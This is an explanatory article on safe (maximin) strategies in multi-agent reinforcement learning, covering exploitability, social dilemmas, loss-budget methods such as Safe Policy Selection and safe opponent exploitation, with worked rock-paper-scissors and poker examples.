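# Safe strategies against adversarial opponents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

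## What a safe strategy guarantees, and against whom

A safe strategy guarantees an agent a minimum payoff, on average, whatever the other agents do. The idea goes back to John von Neumann, who in 1928 proved the central theorem about two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Safe strategies matter in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, because these programs often act alongside agents that their designers do not control. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis et al., 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that shares the road with another car, which may be driven by a human or by another company's software.

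Researchers know a good deal about guarantees in two-player zero-sum games, but much less about guarantees in long games where the agents could also gain by cooperating. Work on guarantees for agents that learn to cooperate has barely begun. All of this work uses the same few definitions.

### Games, strategies and policies

A game has a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. If two players each act once, at the same time, the game is called a matrix game because a table (a matrix) can list all the payoffs. Rock-paper-scissors is a matrix game with payoffs of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. It is also zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. In a general-sum game, both players may gain or both may lose, and in a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff.

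A player can choose an action outright, which is a pure strategy, or by lottery, which is a mixed strategy. For example, a mixed strategy can play rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each. A co-player, or opponent, is any other agent in the game, hostile or not. σ stands for the agent's strategy, τ for what its co-players do, and u(σ, τ) for the agent's expected payoff, which is the average over all the lotteries. A best response to τ is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against τ. When each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

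Most tasks in reinforcement learning last longer than one move, and researchers model these as Markov games. In each state of a Markov game, every agent chooses an action, and the joint action determines each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. An agent follows a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to its actions in each state (or for each observation). Its payoff is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ.

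A matrix game is a Markov game with one state (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*), so the definitions below apply to policies as well as to strategies. But words like "cooperate" change meaning in a long game, where no single step amounts to cooperating. Leibo and colleagues treat cooperativeness as a property of the whole policy.

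### The guarantee

Suppose the agent commits to σ. The worst it can then expect is the minimum of u(σ, τ) over everything the co-players might do. A maximin strategy makes that minimum as large as possible, and the result is the maximin value, also called the safety value:

v = max_σ min_τ u(σ, τ)

A strategy is safe if u(σ, τ) ≥ v for every τ. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, introduced a looser version. A strategy is ε-safe if

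u(σ, τ) ≥ v − ε for every τ.

Exploitability measures the same thing from the other end. It is the distance by which a strategy's worst case falls below v:

exploitability(σ) = v − min_τ u(σ, τ)

A safe strategy has exploitability 0, and an ε-safe strategy has exploitability of at most ε. Testing each of the co-player's pure actions is enough to check either property, because the payoff against a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs against pure actions and cannot be lower than the lowest of them. With several co-players, the check must cover every combination of their actions, so the guarantee holds even if they collude.

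The guarantee holds only on average. For example, someone who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability still loses a third of the rounds on average. The agent must also know its own payoffs. The co-player may know the agent's strategy, but must not see which action the agent has randomly chosen before making its own move.

### Computing it

For a matrix game, a linear programme finds the maximin strategy. (A linear programme maximises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, and standard software solves even large ones quickly.) Let x_a be the probability of the agent's action a, and u(a, b) the agent's payoff when the co-player answers with b. Then:

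maximise v

subject to Σ_a x_a u(a, b) ≥ v for every co-player action b,

and Σ_a x_a = 1, with every x_a ≥ 0.

There is one inequality for each thing the co-player can do. In 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, wrote the programme out for rock-paper-scissors:

- against rock: x_paper − x_scissors ≥ v
- against paper: x_scissors − x_rock ≥ v
- against scissors: x_rock − x_paper ≥ v

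The left-hand sides of the three inequalities sum to 0, so 0 ≥ 3v and no strategy can guarantee more than 0. Playing each action with probability 1/3 guarantees 0. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1.

An agent can compute its maximin strategy without knowing the co-player's payoffs. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, list this as a practical advantage of maximin, along with the speed of the computation. Nobody knows a comparably fast algorithm for finding Nash equilibria, even in two-player games.

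A Nash equilibrium also lacks the guarantee, except in special cases. Tennenholtz (2002), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, discusses a general-sum game due to Robert Aumann in which the row player's payoffs are 2 and 4 in the top row and 6 and 0 in the bottom row. Playing the top row with probability 3/4 yields 3 against either column, so v = 3. The game's only equilibrium also gives the row player 3, but there the row player plays the top row with probability 1/2. If the co-player instead always picks the right-hand column, the row player's payoff drops to 2. In two-player zero-sum games, equilibrium strategies do have the guarantee, because von Neumann's theorem implies that they are exactly the maximin strategies.

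Littman's own contribution was to carry the calculation over to two-player zero-sum Markov games. Let V(s) be the value of state s, and let Q(s, a, b) be the immediate reward for the action pair (a, b) plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Each state then becomes a small matrix game with the Q-values as its payoffs, and one linear programme per state solves it:

V(s) = max_π min_b Σ_a π(a) Q(s, a, b)

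Littman's algorithm, minimax-Q, estimates the Q-values from experience. He tested it on a simple soccer game on a 4×5 grid, against ordinary Q-learning, which looks for the single best action in each state and ignores the opponent. After a million steps of training against a player that moved at random, the Q-learning policy beat that player in 99.4% of games. Littman then froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. Against their challengers, the two Q-learning policies won no games, while the two minimax-Q policies won 35% and 37.5%.

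Ordinary Q-learning settles on predictable play, and an opponent in this game can perfectly block any predictable attack. Minimax-Q also did worse than a true maximin policy, which would have broken even because the game is symmetric. Littman attributed the shortfall to learning that had not yet converged. The guarantee holds for the exact solution, but not necessarily for a learned approximation.

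### Two small dilemmas

Players cannot gain by cooperating in rock-paper-scissors, but they can in a social dilemma. There, mutual cooperation gives the group its highest total payoff, but fear or greed gives each agent a reason to defect. Leibo and colleagues describe such games with four payoffs. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector, and T the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator. A matrix game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R (greed) or P > S (fear) holds. A *sequential* social dilemma is a Markov game with more than one state in which the long-run payoffs of cooperative and defecting policies satisfy the same inequalities.

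The two standard examples are the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, with payoffs that Roman and colleagues scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first.

**Prisoner's Dilemma** (R = 3/4, S = 0, T = 1, P = 1/4)

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3/4, 3/4 | 0, 1 |
| Agent defects | 1, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

**Stag Hunt** (R = 1, S = 0, T = 3/4, P = 1/4)

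| | Co-player hunts stag | Co-player hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts stag | 1, 1 | 0, 3/4 |
| Agent hunts hare | 3/4, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting stag counts as cooperating and hunting hare as defecting. Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can defect out of greed or fear, but in the Stag Hunt fear is the only motive, since nobody gains by defecting against a partner who is certain to cooperate.

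What can an agent guarantee itself? Let p be the probability that it cooperates. Against a defector it earns p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1/4 = (1 − p)/4, in both games. Against a cooperator it earns 1 − p/4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 3/4 + p/4 in the Stag Hunt, and both figures are higher than (1 − p)/4 for every p. So the worst case is always a defecting co-player, and the agent does best in that worst case by setting p = 0. **In both games v = 1/4, and defecting (hunting hare) secures it.**

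The same algebra gives the exploitability of every other strategy. If an agent cooperates with probability p, its exploitability is 1/4 − (1 − p)/4 = p/4, so it is ε-safe in a single round exactly when p ≤ 4ε. With ε = 0.05, it can cooperate at most one time in five. An agent that always cooperates could lose the entire 1/4 that the safe strategy guarantees.

### Why a wrong model cannot void the guarantee

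An alternative to playing safe is to predict the co-player's action and play a best response. McCracken and Bowling point out that a co-player who knows the prediction method can compute the agent's next move in advance. Fictitious play, the classic method, counts how often the co-player has used each action and responds to those frequencies. It works well against a co-player with fixed habits, but in rock-paper-scissors a co-player who keeps the same tally can tell that the agent is about to play paper and play scissors. The agent can lose 1 in round after round, with no limit on its total loss.

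More sophisticated predictors reduce the problem but don't remove it, because no program can model every possible co-player, especially one that is modelling the program in return. A maximin strategy avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on prediction. The inequality u(σ, τ) ≥ v holds for every co-player strategy τ, however wrong the agent's beliefs about its co-player are. It also holds from the first round, whereas a predictor needs time to gather data.

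### Three kinds of co-player

A safe strategy's guarantee holds whatever the other players do, even though their aims can be very different. An adversarial co-player acts to minimise the agent's payoff, even if that lowers its own. An exploitative co-player maximises its own payoff, which may lower the agent's.

Exploitative and adversarial co-players both defect in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they can act differently in the Stag Hunt. If the agent is certain to hunt stag, an exploitative co-player also hunts stag, because it gets 1 from stag and only 3/4 from hare. The agent then earns 1. An adversarial co-player hunts hare, which lowers its own payoff from 1 to 3/4 and leaves the agent with nothing. If the agent hunts stag only with probability p, the exploitative co-player expects p from stag and 1/4 + p/2 from hare, so it hunts stag only when p is above 1/2. When p is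 below 1/2, it hunts hare out of self-interest and harms the agent as much as an adversarial co-player would.

*Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) illustrates this difference with a five-move variant of rock-paper-scissors. An agent that predicts "rock" and plays the best response earns 1.5 if the prediction is right. If the co-player anticipates that response and maximises its own payoff, the agent gets −0.5. If the co-player anticipates it and only wants to hurt the agent, the agent gets −1.5, and the co-player gets 0.5 when it could have had 1.5.

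A co-player that is still learning has no fixed strategy. In the experiments of Leibo and colleagues, each agent treated the other as part of its environment, which kept changing as the other learned. Such a co-player may be harmless at first and exploitative later. An agent that plays its maximin strategy in every round is still protected, because the bound does not depend on τ staying the same. But the co-player also learns from the agent's play. Against a partner who always hunts hare, the learner gets a payoff of 1/4 from hare and 0 from stag, so it will learn to hunt hare. By always hunting hare, the agent therefore helps to cause the outcome it was guarding against, in which it receives exactly 1/4 per round.

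The guarantee thus holds against all three opponents, but it assumes a degree of malice that only the adversarial one is sure to have.

### Two standing objections

A safe strategy can miss most of the reward available against a mistaken or friendly co-player. Against someone who always plays rock, choosing each move with equal probability averages 0 per round, while always playing paper earns 1. McCracken and Bowling reran the entries to the first international programming contest for rock-paper-scissors, and the one that chose at random came 20th out of 25, although none of the others could expect to beat it. *Safe Equilibrium*, a paper on a compromise between maximin and Nash equilibrium, describes maximin play as "exceedingly conservative".

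In social dilemmas, playing safely can instead mean losing the gains from cooperation. Defecting against an unconditional cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns 1, the best payoff in the table, so a safe agent loses nothing in a single round. It also receives a gift of 3/4, where a gift is the expected payoff above v that an agent playing safely gets from a co-player's mistake or generosity. But if the game repeats and the co-player reciprocates, the agent earns 1/4 per round from mutual defection when it could have earned 3/4 from mutual cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, the loss occurs even in a single round, since hunting hare beside a partner willing to hunt stag earns 3/4 and hunting stag would have earned 1.

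Maximin players can, however, earn more than the guaranteed v. Hargreaves Heap and Seven give a general-sum game with three actions per player in which the maximin strategy guarantees 5.5, but two maximin players earn 6.125 each, compared with 5.75 each at the game's only Nash equilibrium. Safe play is therefore not always the poorer choice, even when both sides could gain. They also prove that when each player has only two actions, two maximin players can never both do better than at every equilibrium. In the two dilemmas above, a pair of maximin players gets exactly the guaranteed 1/4, so the objection holds for games like these. One common answer is to give the agent a loss budget, a limited amount below v that it may risk on the chance that its prediction is right.

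The other objection is that v can be so low that guaranteeing it is worth little. For example, a modified Stag Hunt could give the co-player a third action that scares off all the game in the forest and leaves both hunters with 0.

| | Co-player hunts stag | Co-player hunts hare | Co-player scares off game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts stag | 1, 1 | 0, 3/4 | 0, 0 |
| Agent hunts hare | 3/4, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

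Now every strategy has a worst case of 0, so v = 0 and every strategy is safe, with an exploitability of 0, including the one that always hunts stag. The guarantee is true but useless for choosing between strategies. Damer and Gini ran into this problem with an algorithm that picks, from among the ε-safe strategies, the one that does best against a prediction. If the co-player has a punishing move of this kind, the algorithm plays a best response to the prediction, whatever level of risk its designer has set.

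An agent could restore v = 1/4 by leaving the punishing move out of the calculation. But that requires believing that the co-player won't use the move, and a safe strategy is meant to work without beliefs about the co-player. In this example, the belief is reasonable if the co-player is exploitative, because hunting hare always gives it a higher reward than scaring off the game, but not if the co-player is adversarial.

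### The other meaning of "safe"

Much of the literature on "safe reinforcement learning" uses "safe" in a different sense, to mean keeping a system within physical or cost limits, such as avoiding collisions. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) describes two versions of this problem. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agents maximise reward while keeping the expected total of a separate cost below a threshold. The stricter version requires the agents to respect the constraint in every state they visit. That may be impossible from some states, as when a car is already too close to an obstacle to brake in time, so the algorithm also has to find the set of states from which a policy can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. Li and Azizan do this with a "safety value function", which is unrelated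 to v and measures how close the system will come to breaking its constraint.

A safety constraint limits a cost, and in Li and Azizan's setting all the agents belong to one team and train together to respect it, whereas a maximin strategy guarantees a minimum for the agent's own payoff and assumes nothing about the other agents. A car that stops whenever another vehicle comes near may satisfy a no-collision constraint and still get a low payoff, because another driver can keep it waiting at a junction all day. A designer can bring the two notions closer together by counting a collision as a very low payoff, but the maximin guarantee would still apply only to the average payoff and would not rule out a collision on any particular trip.

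## Exploiting a predicted opponent within a loss budget

An agent that best-responds to its predictions does very well when they are right but can lose without limit when they are wrong. In 2004, McCracken and Bowling proposed an agent that can predict its opponent by any method but acts on the prediction only as far as a loss budget allows. The budget grows when the predictions work and shrinks when they fail.

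Predictions can fail even when the opponent is not modelling the agent in return. Ganzfried (2025) showed in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* that existing methods can fail to model an opponent whose strategy never changes.

### A fixed budget

McCracken and Bowling write SAFE(ε) for the set of all ε-safe strategies. SAFE(0) contains only the safe strategies, while SAFE(β) contains every strategy in the game, where β is the gap between v and the lowest possible payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, v = 0 and the lowest payoff is −1, so β = 1. The agent uses its model of the opponent to estimate each strategy's payoff, then plays the strategy in SAFE(ε) with the highest estimate.

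Suppose the agent predicts that its opponent will play rock with probability 1/2, and paper and scissors with probability 1/4 each. If the prediction is right, paper earns 1/4 per round on average, rock earns 0 and scissors earns −1/4. A mixed strategy therefore earns (x_paper − x_scissors)/4. With ε = 0.1, the agent maximises this subject to three constraints:

- against rock: x_paper − x_scissors ≥ −0.1
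- against paper: x_scissors − x_rock ≥ −0.1
- against scissors: x_rock − x_paper ≥ −0.1

Summing the constraints for paper and scissors gives x_paper − x_scissors ≤ 0.2, so the agent can gain at most 0.05 per round. It achieves this maximum by playing rock with probability 0.333, paper with 0.433 and scissors with 0.233.

A cruder method is to play the safe strategy most of the time and the best response occasionally. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, so with ε = 0.1 the agent can play the best response in a tenth of the rounds, and it gains only 0.025.

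| Strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Payoff if the prediction is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture of safe and best response | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.025 | −0.1 |
| Best ε-safe strategy | 0.333 | 0.433 | 0.233 | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| Best response | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

The mixture gains less because it uses only part of the risk it is allowed. It loses 0.1 to an opponent who plays scissors, but breaks even against paper. The best ε-safe strategy also accepts a loss of 0.1 against paper, which lets it play scissors, the worst reply to the predicted opponent, less often. Mixtures are simpler, though, since the designer chooses only one number. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) analyses them for games in which the agent has beliefs about its opponent's type, and shows that trusting those beliefs more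 increases both what the agent can gain if they are right and what it can lose if they are wrong.

A larger loss budget allows a larger gain, but with diminishing returns. In this example, the best ε-safe strategy gains ε/2 per round until ε reaches 1/3. At that point the agent no longer plays scissors, and for larger ε the gain is (1 + ε)/8 per round.

No fixed ε works well over a long match. With ε = 0.1, an opponent who has worked out the agent's method can take 0.1 every round, or 100 points in 1,000 rounds. Against a predictable opponent, the same agent earns only 0.05 a round when it could earn 0.25.

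### Safe Policy Selection

McCracken and Bowling's algorithm, Safe Policy Selection (SPS), changes ε after every round. Before the match, the agent computes v and sets its first budget, ε(1), equal to f(1), where f is a function that the designer chooses. In each round t, the agent then does the following:

1. It finds the strategy σ(t) in SAFE(ε(t)) that does best according to its model.
2. It draws an action at random from σ(t) and plays it.
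3. It observes the opponent's action, b(t), and updates the model.
4. It sets the budget for the next round:

ε(t+1) = ε(t) + f(t+1) + u(σ(t), b(t)) − v

The term u(σ(t), b(t)) is the average payoff of the agent's mixed strategy against the action the opponent actually chose. The agent adds any excess over v to its budget and subtracts any shortfall. It also adds a small allowance, f(t+1), regardless of the payoff. McCracken and Bowling require f to be positive and its average over the match to shrink towards zero. They used f(t) = β/t, which in rock-paper-scissors is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

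Here is how a match might begin if the agent sticks to the prediction above. (A real agent would revise the prediction as it went along.)

| Round | Budget ε(t) | Agent's strategy (rock, paper, scissors) | Opponent plays | u(σ(t), b(t)) | Next budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | scissors | −1 | 1 + 1/2 − 1 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | scissors | −0.5 | 0.5 + 1/3 − 0.5 = 0.333 |
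| 3 | 0.333 | 0.333, 0.667, 0 | rock | 0.667 | 0.333 + 1/4 + 0.667 = 1.25 |

The budget starts at β, so the agent initially relies entirely on its model. Two bad rounds cut the budget to a third of a point, and one good round then raises it enough that the agent can again play any strategy.

### Why the losses stay bounded

The first of the proof's two steps shows by induction that the budget never falls below zero. The budget starts at f(1), which is positive. If it is positive in round t, then SAFE(ε(t)) is not empty, because it contains the safe strategy, and every strategy in it satisfies u(σ(t), b(t)) − v ≥ −ε(t). Substituting this into the update rule gives ε(t+1) ≥ f(t+1), which is also positive.

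The other step is to add up the updates over T rounds. The intermediate budgets cancel:

ε(T+1) = f(1) + … + f(T+1) + Σ_t [u(σ(t), b(t)) − v]

Since ε(T+1) is at least f(T+1), it follows that

Σ_t u(σ(t), b(t)) ≥ Tv − [f(1) + … + f(T)].

**However the opponent plays, the agent's total expected payoff falls short of Tv by at most the sum of its allowances.** In their proof, McCracken and Bowling consider an opponent who inflicts the largest permitted loss in every round, but the addition above covers every other opponent. It also doesn't use the opponent's payoffs, so the game need not be zero-sum, which allowed later researchers to apply the same accounting to social dilemmas.

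With f(t) = 1/t, the sum over 1,000 rounds is 7.49, so the agent can expect to lose at most about 7.5 points, or 0.0075 per round, to the best possible opponent. Over a million rounds, the bound is only 14.4 points. When two players choose at random, the result of a 1,000-round match has a standard deviation of about 26 points, so luck will usually affect the result by more than the entire budget.

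A smaller f gives a tighter bound. With f(t) = 1/2^t, for instance, the total loss stays below 1 however long the match lasts. But after some early bad luck, the agent would have almost no loss budget left for testing a better model.

The bound keeps the agent's total above a minimum, but the agent can still lose points it has won. For example, an opponent might play rock for 100 rounds and then switch to scissors for good. An SPS agent that predicts by counting past actions, as in fictitious play, will have won close to 100 points by the switch and will have a loss budget of about the same size. It will keep playing paper for about 50 more rounds, until rock becomes the best response to its counts, and will lose about half of what it won. SPS permits this because the agent's total is still far above the minimum.

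### The rock-paper-scissors tournament

The proof doesn't show whether SPS hinders a good predictor. To test this, McCracken and Bowling used the 25 programs from the rock-paper-scissors contest in which the random player came 20th. The other 24 all modelled their opponents. In each tournament, every program played every other for 1,000 games, and the researchers ran 50 tournaments for each set-up. They applied SPS to one predictor at a time and left its rivals unchanged. SPS played the predictor's recommended action with the highest probability that the budget allowed.

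Fifteen of the 24 predictors scored significantly higher with SPS, at 99% confidence. Four scored lower, but not significantly. McCracken and Bowling repeated the experiment with Hedge, an older algorithm. Here, Hedge switched at random between following the predictor and playing the safe strategy, favouring whichever had earned more so far. The scores below are totals over 24 matches, averaged across the tournaments.

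| Predictor | Alone | With SPS | With Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iocaine Powder (1st in the original ranking) | 4,123 | 4,116 | 3,932 |
| RussRocker4 (11th) | 1,583 | 2,731 | 2,424 |
| Marble (15th) | 808 | 2,090 | 1,443 |
| Peterbot (25th) | −19,674 | 101 | −1,309 |

The improvement came from smaller losses to strong programs, as RussRocker4's results illustrate. Without SPS, it beat weak programs but lost to strong ones, including by 519 points to Iocaine Powder. With SPS, it lost that match by only 14 points and beat the weak programs by as much as before. The 14-point loss exceeds the bound of 7.5, but the bound applies to expected payoffs, and the average score of 50 such matches has a standard error of about 4 points. Across all the matches that predictors had been losing, their average result with SPS was −3.7. In matches they had been winning, SPS lowered their result by about 4.5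 points.

Part of that loss came from two unusual cases. In one, the program Knucklehead beat Peterbot by 803 points without SPS but by only 279 with it. McCracken and Bowling explain that a slight change in one program's behaviour can trigger a different style of play in another, and they also found a case where this helped the SPS player.

In the long run, Hedge's average payoff is guaranteed to match both the safe strategy's and the predictor's, while nobody has proved that SPS keeps up with a good predictor. But Hedge significantly lowered the scores of five of the stronger programs, and SPS did significantly better than Hedge for 16 of the 24. Hedge can only mix the safe strategy with the recommended action, so it wastes part of its risk in the same way as the mixture in the worked example. Its guarantee is also looser than SPS's over a match of this length. The formula that McCracken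 and Bowling quote allows a shortfall of √(2T ln K), where K is the number of options, which is about 37 points for T = 1,000 and K = 2.

McCracken and Bowling ask who needs SPS, since it made almost no difference to the best predictors and turned the worst ones into mediocre players but not winners. They answer that it serves as insurance. A designer rarely knows in advance which opponents an agent will meet, and giving up a few points is a small loss compared with losing 519.

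### Gifts

SPS still lets the agent fall below v in any match of finite length. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, call this its main theoretical drawback. According to Jeary and Turrini, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, conjectured that an agent could not exploit its opponent without risking any of the guaranteed payoff. Ganzfried and Sandholm then disproved this conjecture in *Safe opponent exploitation* (2012), which they developed into a journal article of the same name (2015).

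Ganzfried and Sandholm call an opponent's strategy a gift if the agent has some equilibrium strategy to which it is not a best response. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent playing a safe strategy earns exactly v against a best response and more than v against anything worse, without taking any risk. Safe exploitation is possible when the opponent plays gifts, because the agent can then risk what it has gained above v.

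**Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts.** The only equilibrium strategy is to play each action with probability 1/3, and against it every action earns the opponent 0. Every action is therefore a best response, so a safe agent gains nothing even from an opponent who always plays rock. To profit, the agent would have to deviate from the safe strategy before it had any gains to cover a loss. SPS can exploit opponents in this game only because its allowances let the agent risk some of its own payoff.

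Gifts become possible if the rules change so that the opponent may also pass, which gives the agent 0.1. Playing at random still guarantees the agent 0, and no strategy guarantees more, so v is unchanged. But the opponent loses 0.1 by passing, whatever the agent does, so a safe agent that sees its opponent pass has gained 0.1 more than safety requires.

### Risk what you've won in expectation

The simplest of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms has the name "risk what you've won in expectation", or RWYWE. The agent keeps a ledger, k, of the gifts it has received. The ledger starts at zero, and in each round the agent plays the strategy in SAFE(k(t)) that does best against its model. It then updates the ledger:

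k(t+1) = k(t) + u(σ(t), b(t)) − v

This is the SPS update without the allowances, and the same induction applies. The ledger cannot go negative, since the agent never risks more than the ledger contains. After T rounds the ledger equals the agent's total expected payoff minus Tv, so the total is at least Tv in a match of any length. The agent may still expect less than v in a single round, but the shortfall cannot exceed the ledger's balance from earlier rounds.

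In rock-paper-scissors with passing, the agent begins by playing at random. If the opponent passes once, the ledger goes up to 0.1, and the agent can play the 0.1-safe strategy from the worked example. If the agent's prediction is correct, the opponent plays rock half the time, in which case the strategy earns 0.2 and the ledger goes up to 0.3. The other half of the time, the opponent plays paper or scissors, the strategy loses 0.1, and the ledger goes back to zero. The agent must then play at random until the opponent passes again, even though its prediction was correct. An SPS agent in the same position would get another allowance in the next round.

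The words "in expectation" are essential. Consider an agent that records its actual winnings instead, in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. In round 1 it plays at random and the opponent plays rock. With probability 1/3 the agent happens to draw paper and wins a point. It now predicts rock again, believes that it has a point to spare, and plays paper outright. An opponent who knows the method plays scissors and takes the point back. If the agent tied or lost the first round, it has no winnings to risk, so it plays at random again and expects 0. Over two rounds its expected payoff is

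0 + (1/3)(−1) = −1/3,

which is below the 0 that it could have guaranteed. The point it won in round 1 was luck and not a gift: the agent was just as likely to lose a point, and in that case nobody would have handed it back. A ledger of expected payoffs records 0 after round 1 whichever action the agent drew, so there is nothing to gamble away.

Ganzfried and Sandholm also proposed two more cautious algorithms. "Best equilibrium and full exploitation when possible" (BEFEWP) plays a safe equilibrium strategy, choosing the one that does best against the opponent model, until the ledger is at least as large as the exploitability of a full best response. It then plays that best response. In the game with passing, the agent would need ten passes before it could play paper once. "Best equilibrium followed by full exploitation" (BEFFE) waits to exploit the opponent until the ledger is at least as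 large as the total worst-case loss over all remaining rounds, so the agent must know when the match will end.

### Tests in small poker games

In poker, working out what the opponent has given away is harder, because a single hand shows only part of the opponent's strategy. When the cards are revealed at the end of a hand, the agent learns what the opponent did with one card, but not what it would have done with the others. Ganzfried and Sandholm assume the worst case. The agent computes the strongest strategy the opponent could have been playing, given the card and the actions it saw, and credits itself in the ledger only with what it would expect to earn against that strategy. The ledger may therefore understate the gifts, but on average it does not overstate them.

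Jeary and Turrini tested adapted versions of all three algorithms on variants of Kuhn poker, a game small enough to solve. In the standard game, two players each put 1 into the pot and receive one card from a three-card deck. There is at most one bet, also of 1, and if nobody folds, the higher card wins. Under perfect play, the first player loses an average of 1/18 per hand because the second player sees the first player's move before acting. In one variant with a six-card deck, the first player's maximin value is −0.0611.

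Their agent played first in matches of 1,000 hands, repeated 40,000 times. They took four types of opponent from Ganzfried and Sandholm's experiments. One chose its actions at random, a "sophisticated" one stayed close to an equilibrium strategy, and another followed an equilibrium strategy throughout. The "dynamic" one chose at random for 100 hands and then played a full best response for the other 900, so it tests the danger that an opponent gives gifts only to lure the agent into taking risks. The figures are average payoffs per hand for agents that had computed their basic strategy on the full six-card game.

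| Agent | Random | Sophisticated | Dynamic | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equilibrium strategy | 0.1407 | −0.0376 | −0.0412 | −0.0611 |
| Adapted BEFFE | 0.1717 | −0.0370 | −0.0420 | −0.0611 |
| Adapted BEFEWP | 0.2017 | −0.0366 | −0.0397 | −0.0611 |
| Adapted RWYWE | 0.2701 | −0.0360 | −0.0352 | −0.0609 |

RWYWE earned nearly twice as much as the fixed strategy against the random opponent and lost no more than the fixed strategy to the equilibrium opponent. Measured from −0.0611, RWYWE finished a 1,000-hand match against the dynamic opponent about 26 points up, while the fixed strategy finished about 20 points up, presumably all from the first 100 hands. BEFFE did slightly worse than the fixed strategy against the dynamic opponent. It exploits opponents only at the end of the match, long after the dynamic opponent has stopped making mistakes.

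The gains against the sophisticated opponent were tiny. An opponent who plays close to equilibrium makes few mistakes and so gives few gifts, which leaves an agent that risks only gifts with little to risk. In Jeary and Turrini's other variant, which has three cards and four bet sizes, RWYWE lost less against this opponent than the fixed strategy did, at 0.0097 per hand compared with 0.0269.

### Safety with high probability

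*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* (Wang, Boularias and colleagues, 2011) limits risk without a loss budget. The agent keeps a set of strategies that the opponent might plausibly be playing and chooses the strategy with the best worst-case expected payoff against that set. If the set contains the opponent's true strategy, the agent's expected payoff is at least v. Wang and colleagues build the set to contain the true strategy with probability at least 1 − δ, and they call the resulting strategy δ-safe.

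The set contains every strategy within a certain distance of the frequencies that the agent has observed. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. After N rounds against an opponent with three actions, the limit is

[2 ln(N + 1) − ln δ] / N,

which shrinks towards zero as N grows. The agent's play therefore moves from the safe strategy towards a full best response.

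The move from safe play to exploitation can be slow. Suppose the opponent from the worked example plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and the observed frequencies match exactly. Their distance from random play is 0.059. With δ = 0.05, the limit after 100 rounds is 0.122, so the agent cannot rule out that its opponent is choosing at random. It keeps playing the safe strategy until about round 240, when it can start to exploit the opponent. An agent with a fixed loss budget of 0.1 could earn 0.05 per round as soon as it made the prediction, but it would never reach the full 0.25.

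More seriously, the guarantee assumes that the opponent's strategy stays the same while the agent collects data. In one test, the opponent played rock 80% of the time for 1,000 rounds and then scissors 80% of the time for 2,000. An agent that has settled on paper loses an average of 0.7 points per round after the switch. Wang and colleagues added a statistical test that compares recent actions with earlier ones and returns the agent to the safe strategy when they differ. But the test runs only after each batch of 256 new observations, and an agent that plays paper for a whole batch loses about 179 points. An SPS agent can also lose points after a switch, but its total expected payoff over all 3,000 rounds cannot fall more than about 8.6 points below the safe value.

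High-probability safety is easier to justify when the opponent is not trying to deceive. Wang and colleagues used their method on a table-tennis robot that had to choose a forehand, middle or backhand stance before a human served. They estimated the success rate of each stance from 600 recorded serves. The maximin strategy mixes forehand and middle and returns at least 46% of balls wherever the human serves. Against someone who always serves to the right, the forehand stance returns 65%. A human can change habits, but is unlikely to have spent 240 serves misleading the robot in order to exploit it later.

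### What the guarantee assumes

SPS and RWYWE require an accurate description of the game, though not accurate predictions of the opponent. An agent using either method must know its own payoffs, as any safe agent must, and also needs them to update the budget. The table-tennis robot had only estimated payoffs, and any guarantee computed from such estimates is only as accurate as they are. In larger games, designers may also have to approximate the set SAFE(ε). McCracken and Bowling warn that this approximation must be conservative, because the agent loses the long-term guarantee if it treats even one unsafe strategy as safe.

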